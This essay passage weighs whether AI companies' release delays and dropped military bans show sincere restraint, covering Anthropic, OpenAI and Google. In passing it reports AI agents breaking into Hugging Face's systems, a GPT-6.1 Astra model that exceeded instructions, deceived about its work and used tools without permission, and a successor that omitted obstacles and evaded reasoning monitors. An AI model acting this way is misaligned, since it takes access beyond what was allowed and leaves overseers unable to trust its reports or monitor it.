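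Anthropic would dispute the upper limit. It has long argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, and that a careful company at the front can influence rivals and governments in ways it couldn't from behind. On that view, the same concern for safety led to both the delay and the lead. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2022, when it had a strong model and chose to keep it private. To explain the change, it has to add that waiting made sense only while nobody else had started. That is plausible and consistent with what Amodei said on the podcast, but it also means that a single competitor's launch was enough to end the restraint.

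### Delays with an end in view

Other companies' delays are easier to assess when the company announced a reason at the time. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text-generating program, in 2019 and two versions of its Astra model in 2026. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

| Model | Stated reason | Condition for release | Did the company meet it? | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
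| GPT-2 | Misuse for fake news and spam | Little sign of misuse of smaller versions | Yes, by its own account | Almost no revenue |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at cyberattacks | A head start for defenders | Unclear; a safeguarded model followed | About two months of public sales |
| GPT-6 Astra | Skill at cyberattacks and weak controls on training | Stronger safeguards | Yes, in its own judgment | Two weeks of some training, longer for larger runs |
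| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work | An unpublished safety "bar" | No; a successor replaced it | Some weeks of sales of a better model |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published a copy of similar size.

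OpenAI therefore did roughly what it had said it would do, and the November release was not a reversal. But the delay was weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would have been willing to do the same. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost little by waiting. Researchers who thought the model harmless mocked the company, but it also received far more press attention than a text generator normally would.

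Anthropic's Mythos had much more commercial value. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos, which it did not intend to release to the public. The company had concluded that a broad release would be irresponsible because Mythos was too good at cyberattacks. It gave selected technology partners access through a program called Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start before less careful developers had equally capable models.

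In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model, to the public. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, described Anthropic as withholding its most powerful model and then releasing "that model anyway". If Anthropic had ruled out selling any model of that strength, it reversed its position within about two months. If it had ruled out only giving the public the ability to mount cyberattacks, releasing a version that reliably refuses to help with them is consistent with the restraint. The reason Anthropic gave in April supports the narrower reading, since the danger lay in how people might use the model. But there is no obvious point at which defenders have had enough of a head start, so outsiders could not check in June whether the partners had got the time they needed.

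Skeptics saw a familiar routine, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and traced back seven years to GPT-2. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2, which makes the comparison easy. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is more careful. It points out that a model Anthropic called too dangerous to release went to forty companies and then leaked, but it declines to call the warnings marketing, arguing that a timeline can't reveal anyone's intentions.

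A company that fears a model will warn people, work on safeguards and release the model later, but a company that only wants headlines will follow the same sequence. The two cases would differ in whether the danger was real and how much the company lost by waiting. OpenAI's findings about Astra, five months later, make it more believable that models of this class are dangerous, although OpenAI has its own reasons to describe its products as powerful. Anthropic also went two months without selling its best model to the public, a larger sacrifice than anything OpenAI gave up over GPT-2. But it kept some of the world's large technology firms as users throughout and won a great deal of attention.

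Stan reports that the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models by mid-June. This suspension of Fable 5 differs from the company's own delay because a government order stops sincere and insincere companies alike. It therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and observers can learn nothing from it about Anthropic's motives. A company also does not deserve blame for resuming sales when such an order ends.

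### The August pause

The first reports about Astra came on August 7, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks, and quoted a White House official as saying the company had voluntarily informed the administration. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) added that OpenAI was pausing only some of its work and would eventually release the model.

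OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), is narrower and more complicated than these stories, which suggest a single pause with a single cause. The company stopped "certain frontier training", some of it for Astra, for two weeks because OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

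OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. These runs were for future versions of Astra and used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The longest part of the pause therefore applied to later models, not the one OpenAI released on September 3.

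OpenAI also had to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing Astra. Its safety framework requires them for any model at its "Critical" level of cyber ability, and the company decided that Astra was the first to reach it. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI then reported evidence that its safeguards were adequate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, which offered the models tempting ways to cheat, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time.

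By OpenAI's standard, the condition for releasing Astra was met, so the release was not a reversal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented the launch in those terms. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, ran most of the tests it described and decided what counted as enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the released model "seemed pretty misaligned".

The pause is less clear as evidence of OpenAI's motives. After its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI had reasons other than ethics to tighten its controls, such as legal liability and the risk of new regulation. It also stood to gain public goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement on August 18 came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.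 But stopping a large training run sets back the next model as well as the current one, and an insincere company could have won most of that goodwill with a shorter pause or by delaying only the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished bar

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model didn't follow its operators' instructions closely enough and showed "higher levels of deception", including about what it had and hadn't done during a task. Jain said it also used outside tools and services without asking for permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels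 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

Outside experts welcomed the decision and wanted to know more about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the standards the model failed, and argued that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car if it knew the brakes sometimes failed.

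Baronchelli's comparison gives a reason to doubt that the withdrawal was a costly signal. A carmaker that didn't care about its customers would still keep such a car off the market, because crashes lead to lawsuits and lost sales. Businesses are likewise unlikely to keep paying for an agent that takes unauthorized actions in their accounts and then misreports them. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for safety, but a company that cared only about profit could easily have made the same choice.

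OpenAI also lost fairly little from the withdrawal. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and seven weeks later, on November 17, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The withdrawal probably delayed a better product by a few weeks.

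OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 doesn't show whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may report much more accurately than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have changed its standard.

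If OpenAI had published a figure in September, such as the highest acceptable rate of false reports, anyone could have compared it with the results in November. Without one, outsiders can be confident only that OpenAI was once willing to miss a launch it had all but announced.

### Why the condition matters

A company that promises to hold back a model until its safeguards work, then releases it once they do, has kept its word. Observers who trust the company less anyway give companies a reason not to make conditional commitments. Observers have better grounds to object when a company claims to have met a condition that it hasn't.

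Observers learn much less from a delay when the company states no condition for release, because companies also delay models for ordinary reasons, such as a serious bug or a shortage of chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that insincere companies delay 30% of their launches for such reasons, and that sincere ones delay 50% because they also wait for safety reasons. An observer who initially gives a company a 50% chance of being sincere should then raise that to only about 63% after a delay. Calling the delay cautious adds little evidence, since an insincere company that is short of chips can say the same.

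When a company holds back a model without stating a condition for releasing it, the eventual release is ambiguous too. The company can say it always planned to release the model once it was ready, critics can say it gave in to commercial pressure, and neither can prove the other wrong. Claude's first delay has this problem. Anthropic explained that it had been waiting for the gap with public models to narrow, but it published the explanation in the same month as the release, too late for the condition to constrain its decision.

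A specific condition, published in advance, constrains the company. If its real problem is a shortage of chips, the chips may arrive before the safeguards pass, and the company then has to keep waiting or publicly break its word. OpenAI came closest to publishing such a condition with GPT-6 Astra, because its framework had defined the Critical level and the need for safeguards before the model existed, although the company reserved the decision on when they were sufficient.

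### Models that stay inside

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

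The report relies on what employees told journalists, and it doesn't establish how many share the fear or how good their evidence is. But these employees have seen the models and have jobs and often shares at stake, so their doubts are better evidence of danger than a warning in a launch announcement, which may help sell the product.

If either company does keep such a model to itself, observers should be careful about how much credit they give it. In 2022 an unreleased chatbot earned nothing and was useful mainly for research. A model that can write software and run experiments is valuable to its developer even if no customer uses it, and keeping it private also keeps it from competitors. The company gives up sales but may gain a larger lead, so an insincere company might well withhold the model too and call it restraint.

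Internal use also leaves much of the danger in place. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had warned that a model could take harmful unauthorized actions during development as well as after release. A company that believes this has to limit its own use of the model and, if necessary, the model's training. Those limits are a greater sacrifice than a late launch because they slow the company's own research. For its length, OpenAI's two-week halt in August is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a much longer delay in selling a model that the company keeps using.

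## Google's ban on AI for weapons and surveillance

Unlike a delayed release, Google's ban on AI for weapons and surveillance had no end date and no stated condition for lifting it, so Google clearly reversed itself when it removed the ban in February 2025. It is harder to say whether the restraint came from the company or its staff, because Google adopted the ban during a staff revolt.

In 2018 Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage to help find targets. That April, thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google's leaders refused at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

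### The list of 2018

In June 2018 Google published *AI at Google: our principles*, which set seven objectives for its AI work and listed four applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons and other technologies built or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and any whose purpose conflicted with international law and human rights. The remaining entry covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but let Google proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

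This list might not have stopped Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort images, and critics could have answered that it directly facilitated air strikes. Google never had to settle the question because it was already leaving the project.

Google also wrote that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. People who remember the ban as a refusal to work with the military remember it as broader than it was.

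Google's principles read more like a policy than a promise or a forecast. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", which is much firmer than a forecast of its future choices. But it also expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" and didn't explain how it would decide on a change or whether it would announce one.

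### What the ban cost

The ban's best-known cost is a chance at JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In October, Fortune (2018) reported that Google was withdrawing its bid, partly because it was unsure that the work would fit its principles. Google had other reasons too. According to Firstpost, it had only a provisional certification to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reported that Google also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors.

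A weak bidder loses little by withdrawing, and it can win some credit with its staff by citing its principles. If Google had a one-in-ten chance of winning JEDI (an invented figure), pulling out cost it about $1 billion in expected revenue over a decade. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion in 2018. Google executive Aileen Black also said that same week that the company would keep pursuing cloud work at the Pentagon and other agencies, according to Edwards (2018).

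Google also faced a less visible and longer-lasting distrust at the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, and that some in the administration feared it would back out again. This distrust remained more than a year after Google deleted the ban. But the officials were reacting to the dropped contract and the protests, so they would probably have distrusted Google even if it had never published any principles.

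There is also some doubt about how strictly Google kept the ban. In 2021, while the ban was in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that under the contract neither company may cut off its services or refuse to supply individual parts of the government. Google describes its Israeli work as "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

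Google can argue that Nimbus complied with the wording of the ban, because the principal purpose of a general cloud service isn't to serve as a weapon. But a supplier that gives up the right to refuse a customer can do very little to enforce limits on what that customer does. If Nimbus weakened the ban, it did so through reinterpretation, four years before Google deleted the text.

### The deletion

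On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the 2018 principles with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It announced them partway through a post about its annual responsibility report, *Responsible AI*, and an update to its safety framework. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote the post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They did not mention weapons or the list they were removing. Fortune reported, as did Love and colleagues, that when reporters asked about the missing passage, Google's spokespeople referred them to the post.

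Parts of the old list survived in a weaker form.

| What Google would not pursue from 2018 | What remained after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | A similar weighing of benefits and risks, now applied to all specific work |
| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
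| Technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights | A general commitment to "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both |

Google thus kept the test that relied on its own judgment and dropped the two entries that named specific activities, weapons and surveillance. In a later interview quoted by Transformer, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He has a point about the method, since the principles have called for weighing benefits against risks since 2018. But the entries on weapons and surveillance had no such test, so Google should have refused a customer who asked for a weapon in 2019, however large the benefits.

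### Do Google's reasons support it?

Google argued in its post that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. The scale was new, but the 2018 principles already distinguished general-purpose tools from custom solutions, and selling the army a model for its paperwork never breached a ban on technologies meant to injure people. However, a supplier can no longer easily tell what each customer does with a model. That is a good reason to limit the ban to weapons that Google helps to build or knowingly supplies, but it doesn't justify designing a weapon.

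Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI. This rivalry predated the 2018 ban, since China's government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Chinese companies had come much closer to that goal by 2025. Competition among American suppliers had also grown, and OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military use a year earlier. This domestic competition may be Google's best argument, though its post didn't mention it. If Google's ban was meant to keep AI out of weapons, it could achieve little once the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, but it worked as well as ever if it was meant to keep Google itself from helping to injure people. The 2018 wording fits the second purpose better, because it limited only what Google would "design or deploy".

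The belief that democracies should lead in AI is a value that Google could have held just as firmly in 2018. It supports an exception for the armed forces of democratic countries, but Google deleted the ban for every customer. It is also hard to see why a democracy would need help with surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Finally, Google pointed to common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and national governments, many of which appeared after 2018. These standards could replace Google's list of banned uses only if they covered the same uses. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, looked through 135 pages of new European guidelines on AI and found no apparent ban on its use in weapons. International law, which Google still promised to respect, permits most weapons.

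Together, these reasons make a fair case for narrowing the ban but a poor one for removing it. A narrower ban was also practical to write. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used his vacation days in March 2026 to draft 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. His draft allowed uses such as missile defense but ruled out untargeted profiling and targeting without human control. Turner says that a leading legal expert on military AI called the draft "actually pretty good" and that Google's senior policy staff never evaluated it.

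### Contracts and the new administration

Critics thought Google's real motives were money and politics. Bicheno supposed that Google didn't want to miss out on defense spending, and Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* presented the change as a sign that large technology companies no longer feared a backlash over such contracts. EPIC noted that the change came shortly after President Trump overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the change. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people directly.

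The timing fits a financial motive, since Google won a military contract within months of dropping the ban. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. That is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, so the first contract alone is a weak motive, though Google may have expected much larger ones to follow.

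Biden's order had never required Google to ban weapons work, so repealing it did not free Google to drop the ban. A more plausible political explanation is that Google wanted to please the new administration, since the government was then pursuing it in court over alleged monopolies. Turner lists Google's exposure to antitrust cases among the pressures that made it likely to give in to the Pentagon. This evidence is circumstantial, but the critics' explanation of money and politics would account for removing the whole list, while Google's stated reasons account for only part of it.

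### Gemini on classified networks

The July 2025 agreements covered prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the outlet sued to obtain. Under its agreement, Google was to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques" and lead seminars on responsible AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models were already available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined them in August 2026.

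Google still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg first reported the withdrawal in late April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

At the same time, news came out that Google had taken a much larger step by amending its existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reported that Google confirmed the deal one day after more than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse such an arrangement. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks (War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

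The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

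The new contract differs most clearly from Google's 2018 list on surveillance, where the standard is now American law instead of internationally accepted norms. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. The new contract therefore allows some surveillance that the old list arguably ruled out.

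Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. It also said publicly that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google may be unable to tell how the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network, and so unable to act on that commitment. In July Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote to the companies to ask what safeguards their agreements contained against government surveillance and harm to civilians.

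### Values or bargaining power

The staff letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but the contract remained in place. Turner resigned, as did a Google director in June (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026) and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori in October. That month, the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had left or were leaving over military use of the company's AI (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

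Google was thus penalized for ending the ban, although much of the penalty came more than a year after the deletion, when employees saw from a contract what the new principles allowed. Fortune (2026) listed a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among DeepMind's troubles that summer, along with delayed models and prominent departures. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he left in August 2026. His departure can't be counted as a protest, however, because no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal, as Turner acknowledges.

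For a company under this kind of pressure, a restraint also helps keep staff. Google's leaders chose to work on Maven before the protests and gave it up only afterward, so any dislike they had of such work had not been enough to outweigh the contract. With thousands of employees protesting, a company with no objection to weapons work could have published the same list. Google's adoption of it is therefore very weak evidence of its leaders' values.

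That Google kept the ban for nearly seven years is weaker evidence of sincerity than the length suggests, because an insincere company would also have kept it while employees could punish a reversal. By 2025 employees had probably lost much of that power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers across the industry. Refusing the Pentagon also became riskier, especially after it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 for rejecting similar terms. Under these conditions, a company could have dropped the ban whether it modestly disliked weapons work or didn't mind it at all.

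Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is better evidence of its values than the ban was. Google had no published rule against weapons by then, and it withdrew without seeking credit. It may have feared another revolt if employees found out, but an ethics review that can stop a $100 million bid is some sign that influential people at Google still object to building weapons. They apparently don't object to selling a general model to a customer who might use it in a weapon.

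Pressure from employees had in effect constrained Google, and management was able to weaken that pressure. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. During those years, the closures were a better sign of whether the ban would last than the principles page, which stayed up until the week Google replaced it.

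## OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI dropped its ban on military work a year before Google did. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The new version prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It removed the phrase "military and warfare", but kept the ban on developing weapons and extended it to using them.

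OpenAI didn't announce that it had removed the ban. It rewrote the whole policy page at once, and Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* noted that the changelog recorded only an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". According to Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the change went mostly unnoticed for two days, until The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that Friday.

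OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that everyday users could easily remember, but declined to say whether the new wording ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

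The first explanation is weak because "military and warfare" was already very easy to remember, and after the rewrite even OpenAI's spokesperson wouldn't say what the rule was for an army. OpenAI was more candid in the second explanation, where it admitted that it wanted to do things the old wording might have stopped.

### Was the old ban too broad?

OpenAI had a fair complaint about the old wording. It told Verdict that it was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it "was not clear" whether the earlier policy allowed this. Read literally, a ban on "military" use would stop an army doctor from summarizing patient notes. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. A company that ignores harmless breaches of a rule will find it harder to enforce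 the rule against harmful ones.

But these examples only justify removing the word "military", which excluded a type of customer. OpenAI could have kept the ban on "warfare", which is an activity, and listed cyber defense, medicine and administration as permitted. Instead, it left open every military use between paperwork and weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it didn't help develop weapons, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous, because command and control systems are part of how a weapon works.

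### From cyber defense to classified networks

For a few months OpenAI's conduct matched its second explanation. When The Intercept (2024) reported in April that Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon, OpenAI replied that it had not been involved and had sold nothing to the Department of Defense. By October, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI as quietly pitching its products to the national security establishment. Microsoft and Palantir had also formed a partnership that August to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

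In December 2024 OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons, to improve defenses against drones. AI News describes the partnership's aim as deploying AI for "national security missions". Protecting soldiers from drones is defensive, as cybersecurity is, so OpenAI could say the partnership fitted its explanation. But a system that shoots down aircraft is a weapon, and OpenAI's policy still banned developing or using weapons.

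The first large contract came in June 2025, a month before similar awards to Google, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI announced a pilot program with a $200 million ceiling and emphasized the Pentagon's administrative operations. The Pentagon's statement, in Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025), mentioned prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The administrative work and cyber defense fit what OpenAI had said in 2024, but "warfighting" is hard to distinguish from "warfare", a word OpenAI had deleted without giving a reason.

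The ceiling also makes the deal look bigger than it was at first. Kundu, in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, reported that the Pentagon paid $2 million at the award. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, identified a $3.5 million contract, active in March 2026, as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Cyber Command both attacks and defends networks, so even military cyber work can go well beyond the DARPA example.

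In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. OpenAI kept its standard civilian safeguards, while Google and xAI had removed some of theirs. The service went live on August 31 for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Much of that work is probably harmless, but in 2024 OpenAI had spoken of uses that fit its mission, and the new contract allows any use that is legal.

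### The red lines of February 2026

Later that month the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines but still wanted a deal (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). On February 27, OpenAI reached a deal for the use of its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

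The contract language OpenAI published is looser than that list. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes US official Jeremy Lewin as saying that the terms refer to existing legal authorities and were the same compromise Anthropic had rejected.

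OpenAI's best reply is that it doesn't depend on this clause alone. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI also controls the safety software and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. These controls could stop some uses that a written promise wouldn't. But outsiders had trouble judging them because OpenAI released only snippets of the contract, as The Intercept (2026) complained.

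After a public backlash, OpenAI announced stricter terms on March 2. The new terms rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further contract change to use OpenAI's services (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The two sides had not formally signed the amendment a day later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Altman called the original deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI tightened its limits after the backlash, which is some evidence that public anger still mattered to the company.

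Pentagon contracts obtained by The Intercept show how far OpenAI's work had moved from securing open-source software. OpenAI engineers can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. In one document, the Pentagon also asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. If so, the rejection is better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than its published red lines, because OpenAI could not have expected credit for it.

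### What is left of the weapons ban

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security work. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and any use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". But OpenAI also wrote that it does not exclude offensive military operations, that targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and that people need not approve every action a system takes if they set the conditions for its use. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the red lines in its Pentagon contract consistent with these principles. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the ban on directing autonomous weapons as current.

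OpenAI then brought the principles into its general rules, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| Usage policies in force | Weapons | Military work |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 10, 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" |
| From January 10, 2024 | No use to "develop or use weapons" | Not mentioned |
| From November 20, 2026 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", but approved partners can get exceptions to certain bans | National security uses need OpenAI's approval |

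The current weapons ban has the broadest wording so far, but OpenAI can probably waive it for the customers most likely to want weapons. The policy doesn't list the weapons ban among those open to exceptions, but its example of work that may qualify for an exception is national security, and supporting targeting or an offensive operation would be hard without helping someone use a weapon.

### One small step after another

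The January 2024 edit was therefore the first stage of a much larger change, though some evidence suggests OpenAI didn't plan it that way. That April, the company denied having any Pentagon sales. It later took months to decide about GenAI.mil, and it says it held off from classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready. In July 2026 it described its principles as "an evolution in our approach", driven by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. Those may be good reasons to change a policy, but OpenAI had first presented the 2024 edit as a matter of clarity.

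Removing the words early also made each later step easier. If the ban had still been in place in June 2025, the Pentagon contract would have openly broken it. Without it, critics could only complain that OpenAI had gone somewhat further than before.

Observers who judge each step only against the previous one will underreact. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insincere company is 1.2 times as likely as a sincere one to take each of five steps. One step lowers belief in the company's sincerity only from 50% to about 45%, but all five together lower it to about 29%. This calculation assumes that each step was a separate decision. If OpenAI's leaders settled the whole course in 2024, the later contracts show how large that decision was, but observers shouldn't count the steps as five decisions.

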